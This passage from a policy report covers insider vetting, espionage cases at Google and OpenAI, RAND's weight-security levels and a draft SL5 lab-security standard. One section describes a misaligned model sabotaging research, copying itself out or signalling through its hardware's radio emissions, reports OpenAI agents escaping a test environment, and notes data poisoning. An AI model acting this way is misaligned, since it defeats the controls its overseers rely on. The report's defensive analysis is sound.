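The second is a Chinese biologist who tests whether unreleased models could help someone make a biological weapon. The lab reviews his "substantive contacts", a concept from the military export rules, by asking whether he travels regularly to countries of concern, stays in contact with their agents or nationals, has business or financial ties there, or has otherwise behaved in ways that suggest he might pass information on. His nationality alone doesn't decide the outcome, but his tests could produce military technical data, for which he couldn't get a licence,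 so the lab would probably have to move him to other evaluations. He could still use the model for work that isn't designed to draw out weapons information.

The third is a Canadian engineer who can copy raw model weights. The lab gives her a detailed questionnaire and weighs her answers using factors adapted from SEAD-4, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability. It keeps checking after she joins, because she may run up debts years later.

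Grading makes sense partly because even good checks mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom would steal from it, and a check that flags 80% of thieves and 5% of everyone else. It flags four thieves and about 250 honest people, so the chance that a flagged employee is a thief is

4 / (4 + 250) ≈ 1.6%.

If the lab uses the same check only on the 50 people who can move weights, it wrongly flags two or three of them, and investigators can look into each case properly. The numbers are invented, but thieves are rare at any company, so every company has this problem. The problem also makes appeals important, but neither the graded scheme nor any lab's published rules let a flagged employee appeal.

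A graded scheme also depends on the lab knowing which access is dangerous. Khawam and Schnabel base their tiers on access to models and weights, but neither of the two best-known criminal cases is mainly about that access. A lab has no intelligence service, so it may also be unable to verify what a candidate says about life abroad. That is one reason the federal offer of vetting help in NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential memorandum, could matter.

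### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a U.S. permanent resident in 2021. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models.

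During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also said an intern used his Google identification card to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

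His case shows how monitoring can fail. Google's entry records showed when his card was used, but not whether he was the one using it. A review of his outside business ties might have caught him, or at least forced him to lie about them. But if the level of screening depended on access to models, an engineer who worked on data-center hardware might never have faced that review.

In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Economic espionage is trade-secret theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or its agents. It carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for ordinary trade-secret theft. Ding's lawyer argued that he "never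 used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions. He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Some of the strongest evidence of intent to benefit the government was Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, months after he had finished copying.

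The seven trade-secret convictions stood. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), and the defence asked for home confinement. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reported that he was also fined $25,000, but Miller (2026) put the fine at $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

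Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage counts. In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

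### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Prosecutors say that around September 28, 2026, he hid a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the television. OpenAI found the device two days later, examined it, identified Alfozan as the likely owner and told the FBI. The FBI arrested him, on October 9 by most accounts.

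He faces one charge of using a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). He pleaded not guilty on November 6.

Prosecutors say security footage shows Alfozan apparently looking behind the television, and searches of his home and phone turned up similar electronic parts and photographs of television panels in other OpenAI rooms. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports that prosecutors also point to his queries in an internal OpenAI tool about meetings with a Saudi ministry and Humain, the kingdom's state AI company, and to his messages with a representative of the royal family. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12. Prosecutors say his wife and child left the country the day after his arrest,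 on tickets that a Saudi military official paid for.

The defence can answer some of this by pointing out that Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years, had a green card, and was due to attend a naturalisation interview on November 6. AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) reported that prosecutors themselves acknowledged two possible motives, to help a foreign government or to improve his own business prospects.

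According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, prosecutors acknowledged in November that they knew of no evidence that the engineer was a spy, had stolen trade secrets or was an agent of another state. They also said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. These statements are compatible because an engineer can have his employer's confidential files on a computer without having stolen them. OpenAI said it had no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data.

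Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, released Alfozan on a $1 million bond on November 24. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Alfozan must wear a GPS monitor and stay in the court's district. His trial is set for January 20, 2027, though his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

If the allegations are true, neither compartment access lists nor limits on who can copy weights would have prevented the recordings. Searching a room for hidden devices works no matter who planted them, and OpenAI's discovery of this device after two days was probably more useful than any background check would have been.

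### Ordinary law and lighter proof of secrecy

Prosecutors charged Ding under trade-secret law and Alfozan under an eavesdropping law that would apply equally to a bug in a law firm. Neither man faced a charge of mishandling classified information. Prosecutors also charged three other Silicon Valley engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, in a case involving transfers of data to Iran, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

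This affects what the government has to prove. The Espionage Act, the main law against leaking defence secrets, mainly protects national defence information that the government keeps closely held. Someone can break it just by keeping such documents without permission. In Ding's case, prosecutors had to show that Google's documents met the definition of a trade secret, which his lawyers disputed, and that he meant to use them for someone's economic benefit.

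Trade-secret law can still produce long sentences, and prosecutors sometimes use it in cases involving military technology. Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a Southern California company, got 46 months for stealing technology for detecting missile launches, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Ding's short sentence therefore reflects the judge's view of his case more than any legal limit.

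### Whether to exclude foreign staff

The labs depend heavily on people from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, which found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked at US institutions.

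These figures don't show what share of lab employees a ban would affect, and the labs don't publish that number. A foreign-born researcher may be a US citizen, and a foreign-educated one may be an American who studied in Britain. The 72% figure probably describes a selected group of researchers, because many people who studied AI in China work there.

Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, has called foreign nationals' access to sensitive information at AI companies a national security threat, Mint reports. She argued that a spy can gain valuable information, such as a company's projects and partners, without stealing a whole model. Administration officials had also suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order, according to Just Security, which cites The Information.

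Supporters of a ban can point out that a government has more leverage over its own citizens, particularly those with family at home. SEAD-4 covers that risk in its foreign influence guideline. But under SEAD-4, adjudicators look at a person's actual ties, while a ban would treat someone with no remaining ties the same as someone in weekly contact with a ministry.

Khawam and Schnabel argue that exclusion would cost the United States the advantage it is meant to protect. China recruits researchers, including some with no Chinese ties, through programmes such as Qiming, and people whom American labs turn away could take their skills there. The size of that loss is uncertain, since many might choose Britain or Canada, or stay in the United States and work on something else. But a ban across the labs would certainly disrupt current work. In June 2026 a government letter about two Anthropic models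 led the company to cut off access for its own foreign employees for more than two weeks.

A citizenship test would also miss some spies. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee and US citizen, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics. A ban using the export rules' definition of a foreign person would not have covered Ding or Alfozan either, because both men were permanent residents at the time of the conduct.

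## Security levels for protecting model weights

Screening lowers the chance that a lab hires a thief, but it will miss some and does not stop outside hackers, so a lab also has to make its weights hard to steal. People who work on AI security commonly describe this difficulty using a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted the scale to algorithmic insights.

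Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent for every thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) a model processes. Weights also fill terabytes, so a copy takes time to transfer, and most staff who use a model never need to copy the file.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 ways to steal weights and sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the best-funded state operations. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each class was to succeed with each attack in a single operation against an ordinary technology company. RAND generally assigned defences against an attack to the lowest security level whose attacker class scored above 1 for it. Eight of the attacks were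 probably beyond the three weakest classes but feasible for states, so a lab needs defences against them only at SL4 or SL5.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the lab keeps the weights | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Inside the company, encrypted where practical | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Only on servers, with a log of every sensitive use | Not specified |
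| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | On dedicated machines, behind software that makes copying difficult | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states, which can mount more than 100 a year | On isolated systems, with hardware that caps how fast data can leave | Four |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | On a completely isolated network that nobody enters unsupervised | Eight |

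SL3 is the first level that deals with insiders. Authorised staff can reach the weights only through a narrow software interface, and sensitive requests need more than one person's approval. The lab also hires an elite outside team to test its systems against attacks, including attacks by insiders. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could never be secure unless the lab cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

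At SL4, the lab uses hardware instead of ordinary software for its most critical protections, because a state may have a stock of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. In confidential computing, for example, data stays encrypted except inside a protected area of the processor where the computation happens. The lab also bans personal devices near the weights, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and vets its investors.

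SL5 is meant to stop the same kind of institution as SL4, even when that institution has made the lab one of its top priorities. The lab cuts the weights off from the outside world, limits what even approved staff can carry out of the room, and either buys hardware and software from extremely reliable sources or makes its own. RAND allowed an exception for models that serve customers, since those must be online, and called for new tamper-resistant devices to protect them. It judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

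The number of layers matters because an attacker has to defeat all of them. If each layer has a chance q of failing against a given attacker, and the failures are independent, the chance that all k layers fail is

qᵏ.

If each layer of security independently fails 30% of the time, an invented figure, two layers fail together 9% of the time, four layers 0.8% and eight layers less than 0.01%. Making the layers independent is difficult. If an administrator can switch off four layers from one account, the administrator, or a thief who steals that account, can defeat all four as easily as one.

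RAND cites government standards at each security level, but it calls for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret and compartmented intelligence only at SL5. At SL3, a lab follows NIST SP 800-171, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. At SL4, it meets FedRAMP High, the strictest federal baseline for unclassified data in commercial clouds. A lab could therefore become much more secure than it is today without exceeding what the government expects of companies that hold no classified information.

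RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. A few thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, SL5 would mainly delay the attacker or force it to take bigger risks.

### The draft SL5 standard

RAND described its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a lab that wanted to reach SL5 had no specification to build to. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, began writing one and published version 0.1 in March 2026 as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026). About 100 engineers and security specialists from labs, government and data-center companies took part in the technical work. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO)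 and Anthropic's deputy CISO, though being listed does not mean that they endorse the draft.

The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. It is mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own research. The SL5 network has no outside connections and so can't serve customers, but such a lab would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

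Thiergart and colleagues borrow heavily from the government:

- NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalogue of security controls, provides the structure. The task force reprints each control it uses and adds its own guidance.
- Impact Level 6 will be the basis for the complete version. According to *SL5 Control Catalog*, a web page about the standard, this is what the Defense Department requires of cloud providers that handle Secret information.
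- ICD 705, an intelligence directive, supplies the rules for secure rooms. They apply to SCIFs, the facilities in which officials read compartmented intelligence.
- TEMPEST rules, which deal with the signals that electronic equipment gives off, supply the shielding.
- The National Security Agency's "Rule of Two" requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

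**Facilities.** The lab does all protected work in windowless, soundproofed rooms called Red Zones, which people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. No wireless devices, cameras or microphones are allowed inside. The racks that hold the most sensitive systems need shielding of 100 decibels, which weakens the power of an escaping radio signal by a factor of

10^(100/10) = 10 billion.

**Hardware.** An AI chip normally depends on the computer it is plugged into, so an intruder who controls that computer may be able to read the chip's memory, which holds the weights unencrypted while the model runs. The draft requires chips that can lock out the host computer, encrypt everything they send to one another, resist tampering and run only code with an approved digital signature. Commercial chips don't yet do all of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, the memory protection relies on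 the host's processor. Chipmakers have to design such features in before manufacturing starts, so a lab that wants them in 2029 has to request them several years earlier.

Every employee fills in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, and the lab assigns every job a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5. It rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest private approximation of government clearances that is feasible, but they doubt that it is enough.

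**Networks.** The weights sit in Weight Enclaves, small isolated sections of the SL5 network. Hardware at the boundary limits how much data can leave per second, which turns the size of the weights into a defence. The time needed to smuggle the weights out is

T = S / B,

where S is the size of the file and B is the limit. Suppose that the weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the limit is one million bits per second. Then T is 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, and the thief would have to use the whole connection all that time without anyone noticing. The same limit would still let the model send out roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second, which is enough for a good deal of research.

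The defence is weaker if the thief can compress the file. A copy a quarter of the size would take about 46 days to steal. RAND's experts had argued heatedly about such limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The draft lets each lab set its own limit.

### How the draft decides which controls apply

The sensitivity levels in the SL5 draft apply to jobs, whereas classification markings and the labels in RAND's insight framework apply to information. The draft reserves its strictest controls for "covered models", which are models that have passed a capability threshold the lab itself sets. Once a model is covered, the controls depend mostly on where the lab keeps an asset.

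| Place | What it holds | What software may run | Who may enter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Enclave | Covered models and the systems that work directly on them | Only tested and signed code | Nobody |
| Rest of the SL5 network | Research code, experiments and less risky models | Signed or approved code, and unreviewed code in confined environments | Nobody |
| Black Zone | Nothing with a network path to protected information | Outside the draft's special rules | Outside the draft's special rules |

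Suppose a new model passes the threshold. The lab moves its weights into an enclave, where researchers can no longer adjust the model by typing commands and watching the results. They have to write the code elsewhere, have it tested and signed, and send it in. A SenL-5 employee and a second person must approve any operation on the weights. Researchers who only analyse the model's answers can work outside the enclave, but still in a Red Zone.

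The draft doesn't resolve a problem with its access rules. Only people graded SenL-5 may be in a Red Zone without an escort, and always in pairs, but every computer on the SL5 network has to be in a Red Zone. SenL-5 is supposed to be for the few custodians of the weights. A lab would therefore have to give its top grade to hundreds of ordinary researchers, which would undermine the grade, or have custodians escort them all day, which would probably be intolerable.

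### What is new to AI, and what is unfinished

Much of the draft would be familiar to anyone who has built a SCIF, but some of it addresses problems that classified networks rarely face. Attackers can use outside data to teach a model hidden behavior or trick it into breaking its rules. The draft requires the lab to hold all such data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no reliable detector for these attacks exists and that the best available ones would fail against a sophisticated attacker.

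A misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, might also act as an insider by sabotaging research or trying to copy itself out. The draft includes some defences that would help, such as the limit on outgoing data, and it notes that an advanced model might send messages by varying the radio signals its own hardware gives off. But version 0.1 has no measures designed specifically for misaligned models. This is a significant gap, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company four months after the draft appeared.

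Training across several sites is another unsolved problem. Each enclave must stay within one building, and the draft bars direct network links between enclaves. Any transfer above the limit must be carried by hand on encrypted drives. Large training runs constantly pass updates between chips, so a run split between two distant data centers might have to synchronise once a day by courier, or might not work at all. Thiergart and colleagues ask for outside help in determining whether a long-distance link can be safe enough to lift this restriction.

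### Similar techniques under different law

Thiergart and colleagues adapt the SCIF rules by replacing classified information with "SL5-protected information" and a government clearance with SenL-5. The company's chief security officer or the site manager takes the place of the official who accredits a SCIF. The walls, doors and alarms can be the same as in an intelligence agency's building, but the system differs from classification because the company makes every decision the government would otherwise make. The task force lists as an open question whether a company that certifies itself gives any meaningful assurance.

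The substitution has practical consequences. The lab decides which models are covered, so it can raise its own threshold when the rules become inconvenient. An employee who carries weights out of an enclave would face dismissal, a lawsuit and perhaps a trade-secret prosecution like the one Linwei Ding faced for taking documents from Google. The lab would also lack access to the strongest encryption devices, which the National Security Agency certifies, and to a federal programme for chips from trusted factories, because both are available only to the government and its contractors.

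A lab's level on RAND's scale is therefore weak evidence of its legal position. To reach SL5, a lab would have to adopt the state's methods and might need the state's help, but its secrets would still belong to the company.

### Where the labs stand

No lab is known to have published its security level on RAND's scale, and outside estimates rest on little public evidence. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company was meeting SL3, but gave no evidence. The paper did not appear online until July 2025, so the claim is easy to mistake for a later judgment.

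In *Security*, an undated talk on data centers and model weights, the SL5 standard's lead author said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, and that she expected labs to reduce this. If she was right, any lab where this happened did not fully meet even SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers. She didn't name the labs in that remark, so it can't be used to rank companies.

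Later evidence suggests progress has been slow on the hardest parts. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked what the field most needed. Confidential computing for weights and other key components came fourth, methods for auditing AI companies' security seventh, and a tamper-proof module to hold weights eighth. RAND had recommended confidential computing and a device much like that module two years earlier. The need for auditing methods also helps explain why nobody can say which level a lab has reached, since outsiders don't yet have an agreed way to check.

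Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 is also some evidence about the company's security level, because RAND's SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and inviting outsiders to look for such flaws is a standard SL2 measure. But OpenAI says the shared code doesn't contain its weights, so the break-in shows that its wider network was weak and doesn't show that anyone could have copied a model.

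*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

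These scores cover other parts of each policy as well as security against theft, and they measure whether a company made a commitment, not whether it kept it. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without clear justification. Many policies say that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so it is nearly impossible to show that a promise was broken. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, so its score of 34% describes an earlier version.

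*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, criticised the security commitments in version 2 of both Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's policies. DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would not protect the models from criminal syndicates or its own employees. In Nevo's reading, OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A company can do more than it promises, but it can also drop the extra measures without breaking a promise.

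The International AI Safety Report, a review by independent experts, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. However, RAND counted one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of weights from models that were among the most capable of their time, citing news reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The absence of known thefts by states is limited evidence that none have occurred, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

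### The proposal for a national sprint

Nevo doubts that companies will reach SL5 by themselves. A foreign state could hide a backdoor in an American model for use in a future war without hurting the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to pay for protection. A lab that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't. Nevo therefore proposes that the White House coordinate a national effort over two to three years, so that SL5 is available if the country decides it is necessary.

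Under the plan, the Pentagon's research agency would fund safer software, and other agencies would help chipmakers build in protections that the government has so far not shared. The National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems four times a year by attacking them with the methods of a state adversary. The largest item is a set of secure data centers that the government would own and run in partnership with companies, much as it runs the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo estimates that the centers would cost tens of billions of dollars.

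That is a lot to spend on a level of security that some of RAND's experts thought unattainable. Nevo proposes proceeding in stages, with a feasibility study first and then small pilot sites that would run models but not train large ones. If the pilots failed, the government would have lost far less than the full amount. But the pilots couldn't test whether a very large training run is possible under SL5 rules, which is the hardest problem for the draft standard.

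Some of the people who argue for public spending on security would gain from it. Gekker and colleagues recommend public money for security that companies can't justify commercially. Several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security tests and audits to AI labs and governments, and one of its founders co-authored RAND's 2024 report. They disclose this conflict of interest at length, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Their recommendations may well be right, but it would be worth hearing from security experts outside this fairly small group before the government committed billions.

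Nevo argues that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't slow AI down, because nobody has to use them yet. This is mostly convincing for the research stage, though the work would compete with the labs for engineers. The main delay would come when a lab adopted SL5. Its researchers could no longer experiment directly on the weights, and under the current draft its customers would lose access to the protected model. Preparing early doesn't prevent these losses, but it does let the country postpone the decision to adopt SL5 until it knows more about what the models can do.

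The effect on competition gets less attention. Nevo leaves open whether the government might one day require labs to adopt these measures. A secure building costs much the same whether a company has 200 employees or 5,000, so a requirement would burden small firms most and might protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from new rivals. Companies that publish a model's weights couldn't comply for that model, since anyone can download them. Shared government data centers could help smaller firms if officials gave them space on fair terms, but officials would then have considerable influence over which companies could compete at the frontier.

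Government ownership of the buildings could also affect whether officials may classify a lab's weights. The executive order on classification lets them classify information that the government owns or controls. Storing a company's weights in a federal data center would not make them government property, but it would be easier to argue that the government controlled them there, on its own machines and behind its own guards, than in a building the lab owned.

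## Facility clearance, and how much of it the labs have

Federal officials already supervise security at thousands of private firms that build weapons, satellites or software for the government. These firms hold facility clearances, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to give up a good deal of control over their own buildings.

### From sponsorship to revocation

A company needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance, and can be sponsored as early as the bidding for a contract. One of five agencies then supervises the company, usually the Defense Department, or the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company must be organised under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Storing classified material requires separate permission, so a cleared firm can keep none in its own offices and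 have its staff do the classified work at a government site.

The agency next looks at the people in charge. The company must name a senior manager who answers for security and can't delegate that responsibility, a facility security officer, and an official who runs the insider-threat programme. One person may hold more than one of these posts. The people in these posts generally have to be US citizens, and each needs a personal clearance at the company's level. Anyone else with real influence over the company, such as a director or a large shareholder, must either obtain a clearance or be formally excluded. The board does this by passing a resolution stating that the person will not see classified information and can't harm the company's work on classified contracts.

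The agency reviews foreign ownership separately. The company fills in a form about its foreign shareholders, lenders and income, and the agency decides whether a foreign interest could use its influence to get access to classified information or disrupt a contract. The agency considers how much the investor's government spies on the United States, among other things. If it finds a risk, it can choose from a range of remedies.

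| Foreign investor's position | Remedy the agency may accept | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, but no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the investor has no access to secrets |
| A board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen with no earlier ties to the company joins the board |
| Control | Special security agreement | The investor keeps a minority of board seats; access to the most sensitive secrets usually needs a special finding that it serves the national interest |
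| Control, with the investor's votes handed over | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens whom the government approves cast the investor's votes |

These agreements come with a permanent security committee of the board and a yearly meeting with the agency. The agency can also ask a company to change its loan agreements or reduce its foreign income.

Once cleared, the company must run an insider-threat programme that collects warning signs about employees from security, personnel and computer records. Many large companies already do something like this, but a cleared company must also tell the agency about adverse information on a cleared employee, even one who has left. Courts have held that the company isn't liable for defamation for these required reports.

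OpenAI never had to show an outsider its evidence against Korbak, Balesni and Wang. By contrast, a cleared contractor that blames an employee for mishandling classified information must send the agency a final report on what discipline followed and whether the employee acted deliberately, negligently or as part of a pattern.

A cleared company must report possible espionage at any of its sites to the FBI in writing. OpenAI told the FBI about the recording device in its conference room, as a cleared company would have been required to do. If classified information may have leaked, a cleared company must start an inquiry at once, report promptly if the inquiry confirms the suspicion, and report again when the inquiry ends. The duty to report a leak would not have shortened OpenAI's 30-day silence over the Medicare portal, because no classified information was involved.

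Inspectors usually give notice but may arrive unannounced. They can examine every area the company controls and interview employees in private. The company also inspects itself at least once a year, and the senior manager certifies the result in writing.

The agency can invalidate a company's clearance, which bars the company from new classified contracts but lets it finish existing ones if the customer agrees. If the company can't or won't protect classified information, the agency revokes the clearance. The agency can take either step without going to court, and the penalties can ruin a firm that depends on defense work.

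### Whose secrets the rules protect

All these duties protect the government's information while a company holds it. Suppose an engineer at a cleared lab leaves two documents in an unlocked meeting room overnight. One is a Secret intelligence report about Chinese hackers, and the other describes a training technique worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The lab must investigate the exposure of the report and, if it finds a compromise, tell the agency. These rules don't require it to tell anyone that the technique was exposed.

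The distinction is less clear for things a company makes under a classified contract, because the rules also cover classified information that contractors develop. The agency that awards the contract tells the company which elements of the work are classified. If a lab continued training one of its models on classified intelligence reports, for example, the new model could reproduce parts of those reports, and officials would probably treat its weights as classified. The original model, trained on ordinary data, would remain the lab's unclassified property.

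A contractor that thinks an agency has classified something improperly can challenge the decision, and can appeal to the interagency panel if it gets no answer within 120 days. It can also submit its own information to an interested agency and ask whether it should be classified. But the information is eligible only if it incorporates classified information the contractor already had access to, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. A training technique that a lab developed from ordinary research would not qualify while the lab alone owned it.

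### The labs' classified work

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million. The Intercept sued to obtain contract records, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that they show an intimate relationship between the military and all four companies.

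Models mostly reach classified networks through companies that already know how to work there. Anthropic's Claude arrived through a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and the data-analysis firm Palantir, announced in November 2024. Palantir runs Maven, a military system for analysing intelligence and planning operations. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Maven's users had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok instead of Claude.

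The lab supplies a finished model, and the government's questions and the model's answers stay on the classified network, where only cleared people may see them. OpenAI said in February 2026 that cleared members of its staff would be involved in its classified deployment. The labs don't publish how many cleared employees they have. Job advertisements are one of the few clues, because the rules forbid a company from advertising its own clearance but allow it to advertise jobs that require a personal clearance.

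Hiring former officials does not give a lab access to government secrets either. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives, was deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even a former official who is still eligible for clearance can see classified information at a company only if the company is cleared and the work requires it. Contractors must also keep clearance requests to a minimum and may not build up a "cache of cleared employees" in advance.

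A lab's researchers are probably not deeply involved in classified work if the military can replace the lab's model within months, as the Pentagon appears to be doing with Anthropic's. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the move away from Anthropic was complete and that Maven had switched months earlier.

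The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about how well Anthropic guarded secrets. Anthropic kept its other government business, and in October it agreed on discounted prices for federal, state and local agencies, including for sensitive but unclassified work.

Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. Separation slows work even on the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where the official couldn't build AI agents or connect a model to an inbox.

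On this evidence, the labs have the part of facility clearance that a software supplier needs, but there is no public sign that any of them runs its main research division under facility clearance rules.

### Applying the rules to a main research division

Suppose a lab has 800 researchers, 240 of whom are not US citizens. Its chief scientist is French, and a Gulf state's investment fund owns 12% of its shares and appoints one of its nine directors. Such an investor is plausible, since Qatar's and Singapore's state funds both took part in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. The lab decides to put its whole research division under the industrial security rules.

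The division can't start the clearance process by itself. An agency may sponsor it only for classified work, not merely because the lab wants better protection for its training techniques. Suppose an intelligence agency provides that work by asking the lab to train its next main model partly on Top Secret reports.

The Gulf fund has a board seat but not control, so a security control agreement may be enough, and the lab would keep full access to classified information. Under the agreement, the lab adds a cleared outside director, sets up the security committee and separates its email and networks from the fund's. If the lab later goes public, it must report changes in ownership that affect control. It must also tell the agency about talks that could lead to a foreign takeover.

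The chief scientist is a harder case. As a French citizen, he can't obtain an ordinary clearance, so the board would have to pass a resolution excluding him. The resolution would need to state that he can't harm the classified work, which is difficult to claim about the person who directs it. The lab would probably have to give his job to someone else.

The 240 foreign researchers would lose access to the main model. Export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, but the industrial security rules don't. A non-citizen can get a limited authorisation only for rare skills that a contract urgently needs and no available citizen has, and it never covers Top Secret or intelligence information. The 560 citizens need clearances. If these took six months on average, an invented figure, the division would lose in its first year

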